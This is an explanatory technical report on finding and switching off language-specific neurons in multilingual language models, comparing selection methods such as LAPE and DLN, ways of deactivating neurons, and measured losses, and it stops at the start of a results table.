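# Removing one human language from a multilingual model by switching off its neurons

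## What does it mean to switch off a language inside a model?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that continues text in many human languages using a single set of learned numbers, its weights. Ordinary training reserves no part of the network for French or Japanese, but some of its internal units, called neurons, respond quite differently to text in one language than to text in the others, and researchers have methods for finding them. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) forced such neurons to output zero while a model ran, then tested the model on text in English, Chinese, French and several other languages. Later studies repeat this on other models and with other ways of choosing the neurons. "Switching off a language" means deactivating the neurons that some method ties to that language, then measuring what changes, including whether the model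 can still use the language.

Researchers study how to switch off a language partly for practice. Developers would like to be able to remove a dangerous skill from a trained model without affecting its other skills, and a human language is a harmless skill to test this on.

### What one neuron computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token is often a whole common word, but it can also be a fragment of a word, a single character, or even one byte of a character. At every position in a text, the model predicts what comes next by giving each token in the vocabulary a probability.

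Between input and prediction, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, for each position in the text. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes these lists through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention mixes in information from earlier positions, so the form of a verb can depend on a subject ten words back. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the hidden state, so every later layer takes the running total as its input.

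The neurons in question are the hidden units of the feed-forward layer. In most recent models this layer has a gate, and a single neuron $j$ does the following with the hidden state $x$:

$$\text{contribution of neuron } j = \mathrm{act}(x \cdot g_j) \times (x \cdot u_j) \times d_j$$

Here $g_j$, $u_j$ and $d_j$ are the neuron's three lists of weights. The first weighted sum goes through an activation function to give the gate value, and the second weighted sum multiplies it. The product scales $d_j$, and the neuron adds the result to the hidden state. For example, if the first sum is 2, SiLU, a common activation function, gives a gate value of about 1.76. If the second sum is 0.5, the product is 0.88, and the neuron adds 0.88 times $d_j$. A strongly negative first sum gives a gate value close to zero, so the neuron adds almost nothing. A mildly negative one gives a small negative gate value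 (−1 becomes about −0.27), which some methods for finding language neurons ignore because they count only positive gate values as activity.

Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, according to Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), *Decodable but Not Detachable*. The output of a feed-forward layer is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so removing one neuron doesn't change the others' contributions to that sum. The removal changes what other neurons compute only in later layers, because those layers receive a changed hidden state.

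### Two ways to deactivate a neuron

Deactivating a neuron means holding its value constant, whatever the text. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. The experimenter therefore has to choose a number, and the choice isn't obvious.

Setting the neuron to zero is the simplest choice, and both Tang and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues do this. The neuron then adds nothing to the sum. But zero may not be a neutral value for that neuron, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even an irrelevant component can push the inputs of later layers outside their normal range, which alone may make those layers fail.

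Another way to switch off a neuron is to replace its gate value with an average instead of zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) sets each neuron tied to a language to its mean gate value over text in the *other* languages. Suppose a neuron's gate value averages 0.2 on French and 0.9 on six other languages. Setting it to zero would barely alter French but would disrupt the other six. An experimenter who wants to remove French would do better to set it to 0.9, which changes its value a lot on French and little on the others. For a neuron that stays near zero outside French, the two methods have almost the same effect.

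Setting a neuron to its average value can do more damage than setting it to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero did clearly less damage than the mean in image-classifying networks. The effect of averaging also depends on which value is replaced. If the experimenter fixes only the gate value, the second weighted sum still varies with the text, and so does the neuron's contribution. Fixing the product of the two sums makes the contribution constant. With zero, both methods give the same result, because the product is zero either way.

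Switching off neurons can be temporary or permanent. Armstrong and colleagues zero neurons with hooks, small pieces of code that intercept values while the model runs, and leave the weights unmodified. Removing the hooks immediately restores the original model. This temporary change is called a mask. A permanent change edits the weights, for instance by overwriting a neuron's $d_j$ with zeros and saving the result. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues permanently zero weights after a training procedure that steers one language into a reserved part of the network.

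Masking neurons to zero gives the same predictions on any text as zeroing the same neurons' output weights, but only zeroing the weights changes the model's file. The masked model still holds every weight it used for the target language, the one the experiment tries to remove. Even the permanently edited model keeps its attention weights, its table of tokens and all its other neurons, any of which may carry part of the language.

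### Loss, perplexity and nats

The usual measure of how well a model handles a language is its loss on text in that language. For each token that actually comes next, one takes the probability $p$ that the model gave it and computes $-\ln p$, a number known as the token's surprise. The loss is the average over all $n$ tokens:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$. Higher loss or perplexity means worse prediction.

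If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their surprises are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 nats. The loss is the average of these, 1.39 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity of 4. A model that spread its probability evenly over four candidates at every step would have the same perplexity. If deactivating some neurons lowers the three probabilities to 0.184, 0.092 and 0.046, the loss rises to 2.39 nats and the perplexity to 10.9. Each extra nat of loss multiplies the perplexity by about 2.72, so three extra nats would multiply it by about 20.

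Comparing studies causes some confusion because Tang and colleagues report increases in perplexity, while Armstrong and colleagues report increases in nats. If one model's perplexity goes from 4 to 10.9 and another's goes from 40 to 109, the increases are 6.9 and 69, but in both cases the loss has risen by about one nat. Converting one kind of figure into the other requires the starting perplexity.

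Loss is also hard to compare across languages because it is averaged over tokens, and languages differ in how many tokens they need. If a model's total loss on a sentence is 12 nats, its average loss is 2 nats per token when the sentence is cut into 6 tokens, but only 1 nat when the same sentence is cut into 12. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) therefore restricts perplexity and per-token loss to comparisons that keep both the test text and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) the same. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces the same principle to earlier work.

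Deactivation experiments mostly meet this condition, since they test one model on the same text before and after switching off neurons. But the condition fails again when someone ranks languages by how much each one lost. An extra nat per token adds 6 nats to a 6-token sentence and 12 to a 12-token translation of it. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding up the surprise over whole sentences that mean the same thing. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) does this with FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages, and reports bits per sentence (a bit is about 0.69 nats).

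High loss can also overstate how much of a language an intervention has removed. If the intervention only lowers the probability of every Spanish token, the loss on Spanish text rises sharply, even though the model may still rank the right Spanish word above the wrong ones. Shilov and colleagues therefore train a small correction to the model's output scores before measuring the loss, so that they don't mistake such a shift for lost knowledge.

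### Reading a damage matrix

Testing the model only on French is not very informative, because a model that has broken down altogether also does badly on French. So researchers deactivate each language's neurons in turn and test every language each time. The results form a damage matrix, like the invented one below, where each entry is the rise in loss, in nats, over the untouched model.

| Neurons deactivated | French text | Spanish text | Turkish text |
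|---|---|---|---|
| French set | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Spanish set | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Turkish set | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Random set of equal size | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The diagonal, from 2.6 at the top to 3.1 at the bottom, shows the damage to each target language. Switching off the French neurons raises the loss on French text by 2.6 nats, which multiplies its perplexity by more than 13. The other values in the first three rows show the damage to languages that weren't targeted. Switching off the French set raises the loss on Spanish by 0.7 nats, which doubles its perplexity, and switching off the Spanish set does about as much damage to French. Turkish barely changes in either case. This suggests that some of the neurons in the French and Spanish sets serve both languages. If the whole French row were high, the French set would probably contain neurons that every language needs. If a whole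 column were high, that would instead suggest that almost any disturbance to the model damages that language.

The last row is the random control, in which the same number of neurons is picked at random and deactivated. Deactivating any set of thousands of neurons does some harm, and the control measures how much. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) uses a random control for this reason, to make sure that an effect does not come from the neuron count alone. Armstrong and colleagues subtract the control from every entry. Doing the same here changes the French row to 2.5, 0.6 and 0.0, so the 0.2 nats that Turkish seemed to lose were general damage.

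After subtraction, the diagonal of the invented matrix averages 2.5 nats and the other six entries average 0.2, a ratio of 12.5 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues use this ratio to summarize how selective the damage is. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* uses a similar ratio without subtracting a control, which gives 7.9 on the same invented data. The two averages are more informative than their ratio, which becomes unstable when the damage to the other languages is tiny. If the off-diagonal average fell from 0.2 to 0.02, the ratio would jump to 125 even though the damage to the target languages had not changed.

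A random control can be unfair. A few neurons are highly active on all text, and deactivating them hurts performance in every language. Armstrong and colleagues exclude the most active 0.1 percent of neurons from both the language sets and the random set. Averaging needs another precaution because it shifts each selected neuron by the same gap between languages that led the method to select it. Random neurons would normally shift less, so *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* adds a control that shifts random neurons in the same layers by an equal number of standard deviations.

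### Why a language makes a convenient test

To test whether a model has lost a language, one first has to identify which text is in that language. This is nearly a solved problem for major languages in clean text. *GlotLID* (2023), a program that labels text by language, has an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels, where 1 is perfect) of 0.987 for English, 0.999 for German and above 0.999 for French on an earlier version of the FLORES+ sentences. Rarer languages and messier text are harder. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such programs on lines from web pages, and none averaged above 0.80, even on the languages it was built to cover. Closely related languages are also hard to tell apart. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the supposedly Bosnian text in one large web collection was Serbian in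 Latin script.

Dangerous knowledge is much harder to identify in text than French. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. For their language experiment, they translated a set of English children's stories into Spanish, so they knew the correct label of every story without a classifier.

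The skill is also easy to measure, because anyone with ordinary text in a language can compute the model's loss on it, without writing test questions or asking about anything dangerous. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to make a small model forget Korean while keeping English, and tracked the loss for each language on half a million tokens held back from training. The model's other languages also serve as a comparison group. They can express the same content as the target language, so if the model still handles them but fails at the target language, the damage is unlikely to be general.

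A language is easy to target in one respect, because its script and vocabulary distinguish it from other languages on almost every line. A text on dangerous biology, by contrast, shares most of its words with a harmless textbook.

The rest of the argument relies on four measurements. The first is the collapse of the target language, measured by the model's loss and by the text it writes. The second is harm to the other languages, shown in the off-diagonal entries. The third is harm to reasoning, usually measured as the change in the model's score on mathematics problems. The fourth is how much further training, in steps or tokens of text, the altered model needs to recover the language. Lee and colleagues use relearning to tell whether an ability has been removed or the model merely no longer displays it.

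## How do researchers find the neurons that belong to one language?

Every method for finding language-specific neurons starts by running a model on a large amount of text and giving each neuron a score for a language. Some methods score a neuron by how active it is, and others estimate how much it changes the model's output. The methods also differ in how they treat neurons that several languages share. As a result, two methods can pick quite different neurons from the same model.

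### Counting how often a neuron fires

Many later studies use or compare themselves with language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang and colleagues introduced. They ran models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. A neuron "fires" on a token if its gate value is above zero. Its firing rate $r_k$ is the fraction of tokens in language $k$ on which it fires. LAPE divides each rate by the sum of the rates over all languages, which gives shares $p_k$ that add up to 1, and then computes the entropy of those shares:

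$$p_k = \frac{r_k}{\sum_{m} r_m}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of the firing, and highest when all languages have equal shares. Suppose a neuron fires on 0.80 of French tokens, 0.05 of English, 0.05 of Chinese and 0.10 of Spanish. These rates add up to 1, so they are also the shares. The four terms of the sum are 0.18, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.23, and the entropy is about 0.71. A neuron with equal rates in all four languages would have an entropy of $\ln 4$, or 1.39.

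Tang and colleagues keep the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy. But entropy depends only on the shares, so a neuron that fires a thousand times less often in every language than the one in the example would also get 0.71, even though it almost never fires. They therefore count a neuron as specific to a language only if its firing rate in that language is above the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. For LLaMA-2 70B, a model from Meta, that threshold is 0.515. The neuron in the example passes it only for French.

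A neuron can have low entropy and still fire on more than one language. One that fires on 60 percent of French tokens, 60 percent of Spanish tokens and nothing else has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, which is slightly lower than in the example above. LAPE puts it on both the French and Spanish lists. In LLaMA-2 70B, the method found about 23,000 neurons, but the seven lists have about 34,500 entries in total, so the average neuron is on about one and a half lists.

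The result also depends on which languages the researcher includes. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model. The Swedish and Danish lists shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each list. If they had left out Danish, a neuron that fires for both languages could have looked specific to Swedish.

Tang and colleagues compared LAPE with simpler rules on LLaMA-2 7B, selecting 1 percent of the neurons or weights each time. One rule computed the entropy from average activation values instead of firing rates. Deactivating the neurons selected this way for Indonesian also harmed Spanish. Another rule selected every neuron that fires on more than 95 percent of a language's tokens, and a third selected weights that changed when the model received extra training in one language. Neither of these produced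 damage specific to the targeted language. With LAPE, most of the damage was to the language whose neurons were deactivated.

### Treating a neuron as a language detector

Another approach measures how well a single neuron's output separates French text from other text. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of each text. For each neuron, they sorted all 3,000 texts by that average and scored the neuron by how close the French texts came to the top.

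The score is called average precision. Going down the sorted list, one stops at each French text and notes what fraction of the texts so far are French. The average of these fractions is the score:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{French}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{French}} \frac{\text{French texts down to rank } i}{\text{all texts down to rank } i}$$

If the only two French texts are at ranks 1 and 3, the fractions are 1 and 2/3, and the score is 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1. With 500 French texts among 3,000, a random order scores about 0.17, and a list with all the French texts at the bottom scores about 0.09.

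Such a neuron at the bottom is also informative, because its output is unusually low whenever the text is French. Kojima and colleagues therefore kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. To test them, they fixed each neuron at its median output for the target language and let the model write freely. In a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model, 12 percent of the texts were in the target language before the change, averaged over six languages. Fixing the top 1,000 neurons raised this to 55 percent, the bottom 1,000 to 60 percent, and both groups together to 93 percent. So neurons with low output for a language do affect whether the model writes it. But because the experiment didn't switch the neurons off, it shows only that they can make the model write in a language, not that the model would lose the language without them.

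Kojima and colleagues also define neurons more broadly than the other activity-based studies in this report. They count 1.36 million in LLaMA-2 7B, while Tang and colleagues count about 352,000. The larger number matches the total number of outputs from all the weight matrices in the layers, including the attention matrices.

Average precision works poorly for neurons shared between languages. A neuron that responds equally to French and Spanish, and to nothing else, scores only about 0.5 for French, because the Spanish texts count as mistakes. It ranks below any neuron that separates French cleanly. Kojima and colleagues found that no two languages shared more than 5 percent of their neurons, but the method makes large overlaps unlikely. Averaging over a whole text can also hide a neuron that responds strongly to only a few French words.

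### Comparing how strongly a neuron responds

Armstrong and colleagues measure the strength of a neuron's response instead of how often it fires. They take the product of the two weighted sums, which is the number that scales the neuron's output, and average its absolute value over all the tokens in a language. If $M_{k}$ is this average for language $k$, the neuron's share for that language is

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{M_k}{\sum_m M_m}$$

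The researchers compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, so a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each. A neuron with averages of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 has a share of 0.6 for English. For each of the four, the researchers ranked all neurons by how far their share exceeded 0.25 and took the top 2 percent.

Researchers leave the 0.1 percent of neurons that are always active out of this ranking, because one that responds only slightly more to Spanish could otherwise end up in the Spanish set.

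Because the method always takes 2 percent of the model's neurons, many of the chosen neurons have only a moderate preference. In Mistral-7B, 2 percent is about 9,200 neurons for each language, or nearly 37,000 in total. Only about 3,900 of the model's neurons have a share above 0.6 for anything, so roughly nine in ten of the chosen neurons must be below that level.

Taking absolute values also hides whether a neuron's product is positive or negative. If the product is always 0.5 on Spanish text and always −0.5 on Chinese text, the neuron's shares for the two languages are equal, even though it pushes the hidden state in opposite directions. The method also cannot distinguish a Spanish neuron from one used for all the Romance languages if the comparison includes no French, Italian or Portuguese.

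### Comparing whole distributions

A firing rate or an average reduces thousands of values to one number. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* proposes a method, DLN for short, that keeps the full range of gate values. For each neuron it draws one histogram per language, using 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and measures how much any two histograms overlap:

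$$S[k,m] = \int \min\big(f_k(v),\, f_m(v)\big)\, dv$$

Here $f_k(v)$ is how common the gate value $v$ is in language $k$. Identical histograms have an overlap of 1, and histograms with no values in common have an overlap of 0. For example, suppose a neuron's values are low, medium and high on 10, 20 and 70 percent of French tokens, and on 60, 30 and 10 percent of Spanish tokens. The smaller percentages at each level are 10, 20 and 10, which add up to an overlap of 0.4.

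DLN then divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. The neuron's languages are those in the smaller group. Suppose French overlaps with English by 0.20, Spanish by 0.35 and Japanese by 0.10, while the other three languages overlap heavily with each other. French then forms its own group, and its largest overlap with the others is 0.35. This is below the cutoff of 0.40 used for Llama-3.1-8B, so DLN selects the neuron and assigns it to French. If the French and Spanish histograms had been nearly identical but had overlapped little with the other two, DLN would have assigned the neuron to both French and Spanish.

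This approach picks up several kinds of neuron that LAPE leaves out. With seven languages, the highest possible entropy is $\ln 7$, or 1.95. A neuron whose gate value is always positive but much larger in French fires all the time in every language, so its entropy is 1.95 and LAPE discards it. If a neuron has negative values in English and positive values in the other six languages, its entropy is $\ln 6$, or 1.79, and LAPE discards it too. A neuron with negative values in every language fails LAPE's threshold, even if its English values are clearly separate from the rest.

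LAPE also relies on the gate value being positive only some of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate value is positive about a quarter of the time, but the full product of the two sums is positive half the time, whatever the language. When the researchers used the product to choose the neurons, the ratio of damage to the target language to damage to other languages fell from 23 to 4.5 for LAPE's set and from 274 to 194 for DLN's set.

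DLN has limitations too. It uses overlap to measure how well a neuron separates languages, but a neuron can separate them well while adding very little to the hidden state. The overlap also ignores how far apart two histograms are once they no longer overlap. This second omission seems harmless, because when the researchers tried a distance measure that rewards larger gaps, switching off the same number of neurons did about half as much damage to the target languages.

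### LAPE and DLN on the same model

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* provides the most direct comparison of scoring rules so far, running LAPE and DLN on Llama-3.1-8B with the same seven languages. LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and DLN selected 2,972 that belong to a single language. A variant of LAPE by Shimao Zhang and colleagues, which also favours neurons with a high firing rate in at least one language, selected 1,814.

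The researchers deactivated each language's neurons and measured how much the loss increased on Wikipedia text in that language. They tested two methods of deactivation, zeroing the gate values and averaging them over the other six languages. The last four columns give the increases in loss in nats.

| Language | LAPE neurons | DLN neurons | LAPE, zeroed | DLN, zeroed | LAPE, averaged | DLN, averaged |
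|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 188 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| French | 822 | 780 | 0.121 | 0.297 | 0.141 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.075 | 1.843 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 0.239 | 0.419 | 0.336 | 0.605 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 199 | 0.406 | 0.881 | 0.918 | 1.662 |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 1.724 | 0.834 | 2.169 | 1.596 |
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.332 | 0.009 |
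| Total or mean | 4,587 | 2,972 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.20 |

With averaging, DLN's neurons did about twice as much damage as LAPE's, even though there were fewer of them. The paper's headline figure is that DLN does 4.9 times as much damage per neuron. The researchers divide each language's damage by its number of neurons and then average over the seven languages, so English, with 188 neurons, counts as much as Indonesian, with 915. Dividing the total damage by the total number of neurons instead gives a ratio of about 3.3. On the FLORES+ sentences, the researchers' method gives 5.4.

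Only 989 neurons are on both lists, so almost four fifths of LAPE's neurons are missing from DLN's list. When the researchers tested the groups separately, switching off the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE selected raised the loss on the target language by 0.10 nats on average, compared with 0.30 for the 1,983 that only DLN selected. Switching off the 989 shared neurons raised it by 0.27 and did almost no harm to other languages. Neurons that both rules select are therefore a fairly safe choice, while many of LAPE's other neurons seem to do little for the language they are supposed to belong to.

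DLN performs worst on Chinese because it classifies most of the neurons that respond to Chinese as shared with Japanese, leaving only 27 for Chinese alone.

### Why the replacement value matters

The two methods differ most on English. Tang and colleagues had already noticed that LAPE finds only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, against about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. They suggested that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it dominates the training data. The DLN results suggest another reason. LAPE treats negative gate values as inactive, and about 70 percent of the English neurons that DLN found have a negative average gate value on English text.

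Those neurons are also why DLN's English column changes so much between the two tests. Their gate values average 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on the other languages, so on English text zeroing barely changes the values, while averaging changes them a lot.

LAPE counts a neuron as active when its value is above zero, so setting the value to zero is a natural way to switch the neuron off. DLN gives zero no special meaning, so the researchers instead replaced each neuron's value with its average over other languages, which at least stays within the neuron's normal range. This didn't put LAPE at a disadvantage, because averaging did slightly more damage than zeroing for its neurons too.

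Zeroing a neuron tests whether the model needs what the neuron adds. The model apparently doesn't need DLN's English neurons, since it predicts English almost as well without them. Averaging instead gives the model values it would normally have when reading another language, so the damage may come from a misleading signal rather than the loss of something useful. In a separate experiment that supports this reading, the researchers gave the model English text, set English neurons to their non-English averages, and activated the neurons of another language. The model wrote in the intended language 75 percent of the time when they used the English neurons with negative averages, but only 1 percent of the time when they used LAPE's English neurons. The neurons with negative averages seem to signal that the text is not English.

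A large shift is not harmful in itself. In the control described earlier, shifting random neurons by an equal number of standard deviations raised the target loss by only 0.013 nats on average, compared with 1.20 for DLN's neurons. But random neurons carry little information about language, so the control doesn't show whether the harm from shifting DLN's neurons comes from a misleading signal or a missing one.

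Spanish is harder to explain because replacing the values of DLN's Spanish neurons with their averages does eleven times as much damage as setting them to zero, even though their mean gate value on other languages is about −0.01. For a typical neuron, the two replacements should be almost the same. A few neurons that are unusually active outside Spanish could cause the difference without being noticeable in the mean over all 616.

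DLN's advantage is much smaller under zeroing. Zeroing its neurons does slightly less total damage than zeroing LAPE's, 0.37 nats against 0.41, though there are 35 percent fewer of them. Calculated in the same way as the headline figure of 4.9, the damage per neuron is about 2.4 times LAPE's, so roughly half of the headline figure comes from the choice of replacement value. DLN still finds more effective neurons in most languages, but the lower figure is the right one for comparing it with studies that zero neurons.

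### Estimating what a neuron contributes

All the methods so far look at a neuron's activity and ignore what the activity does. Other methods try to estimate the neuron's effect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, measure how much a layer's output changes when they remove a neuron. If $T$ is the layer, $h$ its input for some document and $T_{\setminus N}$ the same layer without neuron $N$, the importance of the neuron is the length of the difference:

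$$\text{importance}(N) = \lVert T_{\setminus N}(h) - T(h) \rVert_2$$

This is easy to calculate for a hidden unit in the feed-forward layer, because the difference is the neuron's own contribution. The importance on a single token is the absolute value of the product of the two sums, multiplied by the length of $d_j$, the neuron's list of output weights. A very active neuron with tiny output weights therefore gets a low score, though LAPE or DLN might rank it highly.

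Zhao and colleagues also use "neuron" for any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention. To score a column that affects which earlier tokens the model attends to, they recalculate the attention weights without that column and measure the change.

A neuron is classed as French if its importance reaches a fixed threshold on every French document in the collection. This is strict, since the collections contain between 20,000 and 180,000 documents. A neuron with a 99.99 percent chance of reaching the threshold on each document, independently, would have only a 14 percent chance of reaching it on all 20,000. The rule therefore favours neurons that are important throughout French text and excludes any that are important only for, say, a verb form found mainly in novels.

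The method also never compares one language with another, so a neuron that matters for every document in every language will appear on every list. Zhao and colleagues found that such neurons make up 0.02 percent of the model, and that sparing them barely changed the effect of deactivation on mathematics problems. Still, the method measures only the change in a layer's output, which may not match how much that change affects later layers.

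Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, go further and estimate the change in the loss itself. They score individual weights, not neurons. The exact importance of a weight $\theta_j$ is the change in loss when it becomes zero, but testing billions of weights one at a time would take far too long. They use an approximation instead:

$$\text{importance}(\theta_j) = \big|\,\text{loss} - \text{loss with } \theta_j = 0\,\big| \;\approx\; |g_j\,\theta_j|$$

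Here $g_j$ is the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. Multiplying it by $\theta_j$, the weight's distance to zero, gives a straight-line estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. If the weight is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.04, removing the weight should change the loss by about 0.02 nats. One backward pass computes the gradients for all the weights. The estimate is good when the loss changes at a nearly constant rate between the weight's current value and zero, and can be badly wrong otherwise.

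They gave LLaMA-2 further training in six languages, namely Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese, and added up each weight's scores along the way. For each language they took the top 1 percent. They then removed every weight that was also on another language's list:

$$\text{Russian only} = \text{Russian} \setminus (\text{Arabic} \cup \text{Spanish} \cup \text{Chinese} \cup \text{Korean} \cup \text{Vietnamese})$$

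The subtraction is essential because the weights that score highest across all six languages are ones the model needs for any language. But it protects only the languages in the comparison. Ukrainian was not one of the six, and removing the Russian weights damaged it too. The subtraction also leaves out any weight that only Russian and Spanish need.

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) uses a technique called relevance propagation to trace the model's output back to its neurons. The technique starts from a score the model gives its output and divides that score among the units that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. If two neurons added 7 and 3 to a score of 10, their relevance is 7 and 3. It then divides those amounts among the units in the layer below and repeats this down through the layers, keeping the total the same at each one. Each neuron ends up with one relevance value per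 text.

To find neurons tied to a language, Le and Li look at how these values vary from text to text. They use kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}$$

$R$ is the neuron's relevance on a text, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $R$. Researchers rescale the kurtosis within each layer and look for neurons whose rescaled kurtosis is high for the target language and low for the others.

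Kurtosis is an odd choice because a neuron that contributes heavily and steadily to all French text can get a low score, although the model may rely on it. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one French text in a hundred, and 0 on the rest, has a kurtosis of 98. If it has a relevance of 1 on half the texts, and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis is 1. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change the kurtosis. Le and Li use kurtosis only to find candidates, then set those neurons to zero and test whether the model's performance drops more in the target language than in others.

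### Preferring a language and needing it

Le and Li added this last step because a neuron can prefer a language, in the sense of being most active on it, without being necessary for it. A neuron may fire only on French text but have output weights so small that the model loses nothing without it. Another may be equally active in every language but matter mostly for French, because other neurons can do its work in English. Both LAPE and DLN would miss this second kind of neuron.

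When Le and Li zeroed LAPE's neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, scores on tests of English, Chinese and Vietnamese hardly changed. They concluded that LAPE finds neurons that respond preferentially to a language, not neurons the model needs for it. That conclusion is probably too general, because in the DLN experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing LAPE's Japanese neurons raised the loss on Japanese by 1.7 nats, so the model clearly needed at least some of them. In the same experiments, the effect was much weaker for the three languages Le and Li tested, ranging from 0.004 nats for English to 0.41 for Vietnamese. How much a model needs the neurons LAPE finds seems to depend on the language, and perhaps on whether the test measures loss or correct answers.

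The effects of individual neurons don't simply add up, so even a perfect estimate of each neuron's effect would not show which neurons a language needs. If two neurons perform the same function, removing either one barely affects the model's performance and both get low scores, but removing both could reduce it a great deal. To find out what a set of neurons does, researchers have to deactivate the whole set at once and measure how much of the model's ability in the language remains.

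## How far does the target language collapse?

Switching off a language's neurons can leave a model almost as good at that language as before, or no better than chance at predicting it. The result depends on the language, the number of neurons switched off, and how researchers measure the damage.

### The first demonstrations

In 2024, Tang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 70B's writing after setting its LAPE neurons for one language to zero. They asked the model questions in six languages, leaving out mathematics and programming, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. Each set of neurons in this table makes up only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the model's total.

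| Language | Neurons in its set | Untouched model | Random neurons off | Own neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5,153 | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 |
| French | 6,082 | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 |
| Spanish | 6,154 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 |
| Vietnamese | 4,980 | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 |
| Indonesian | 6,106 | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 |
| Japanese | 5,216 | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 |

Every language's rating falls when its neurons are switched off, by 1.84 points for Chinese but only 0.96 for Vietnamese. The average rating falls from 3.79 to 2.40, while switching off random neurons leaves it at 3.78. Since the lowest possible rating is 1, the average falls by about half of the most it could.

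The effect may be weaker in smaller models. Le and Li ran a similar test on LLaMA-2 7B, with GPT-4o as the judge. Zeroing LAPE's Chinese neurons raised the Chinese rating slightly, from 2.37 to 2.67. Zeroing the Chinese neurons they chose by relevance propagation lowered it to 1.47, compared with 2.16 for a random set of the same size. Zeroing their English neurons lowered the English rating from 3.23 to 1.64, but zeroing random neurons lowered it to 2.10, so most of that drop was general damage.

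Zhao and colleagues found a much larger drop. They had two seven-billion-parameter chat models, Vicuna and Mistral, summarize news articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. For each language they deactivated about 0.13 percent of the neurons, also counting rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons. Vicuna's average score fell from 26.6 to 0.37, and its Chinese score fell from 61.1 to zero. Mistral's average fell from 25.8 to 0.21. Deactivating the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed neither average by more than 0.1.

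A score near zero means the summaries have almost nothing in common with the references. Zhao and colleagues say the models no longer produced meaningful content, but a good summary in the wrong language would score about as badly. The random control also doesn't rule out a more general breakdown, because the 0.02 percent of neurons that matter in every language could make up about a sixth of each language's set, and a random set would include hardly any of them. For this test the researchers report scores only in the target language, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse was specific to that language.

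### Losses of several nats

In August 2026, Armstrong and colleagues reported results for three chat models, measuring the damage as a rise in loss, which has no upper limit. For each of English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, they zeroed 2 percent of the neurons, seven to nine times the share that Tang and colleagues switched off per language. The figures below are averages over all four, after subtracting the random control.

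| Model | Neurons switched off | Added loss (nats) | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
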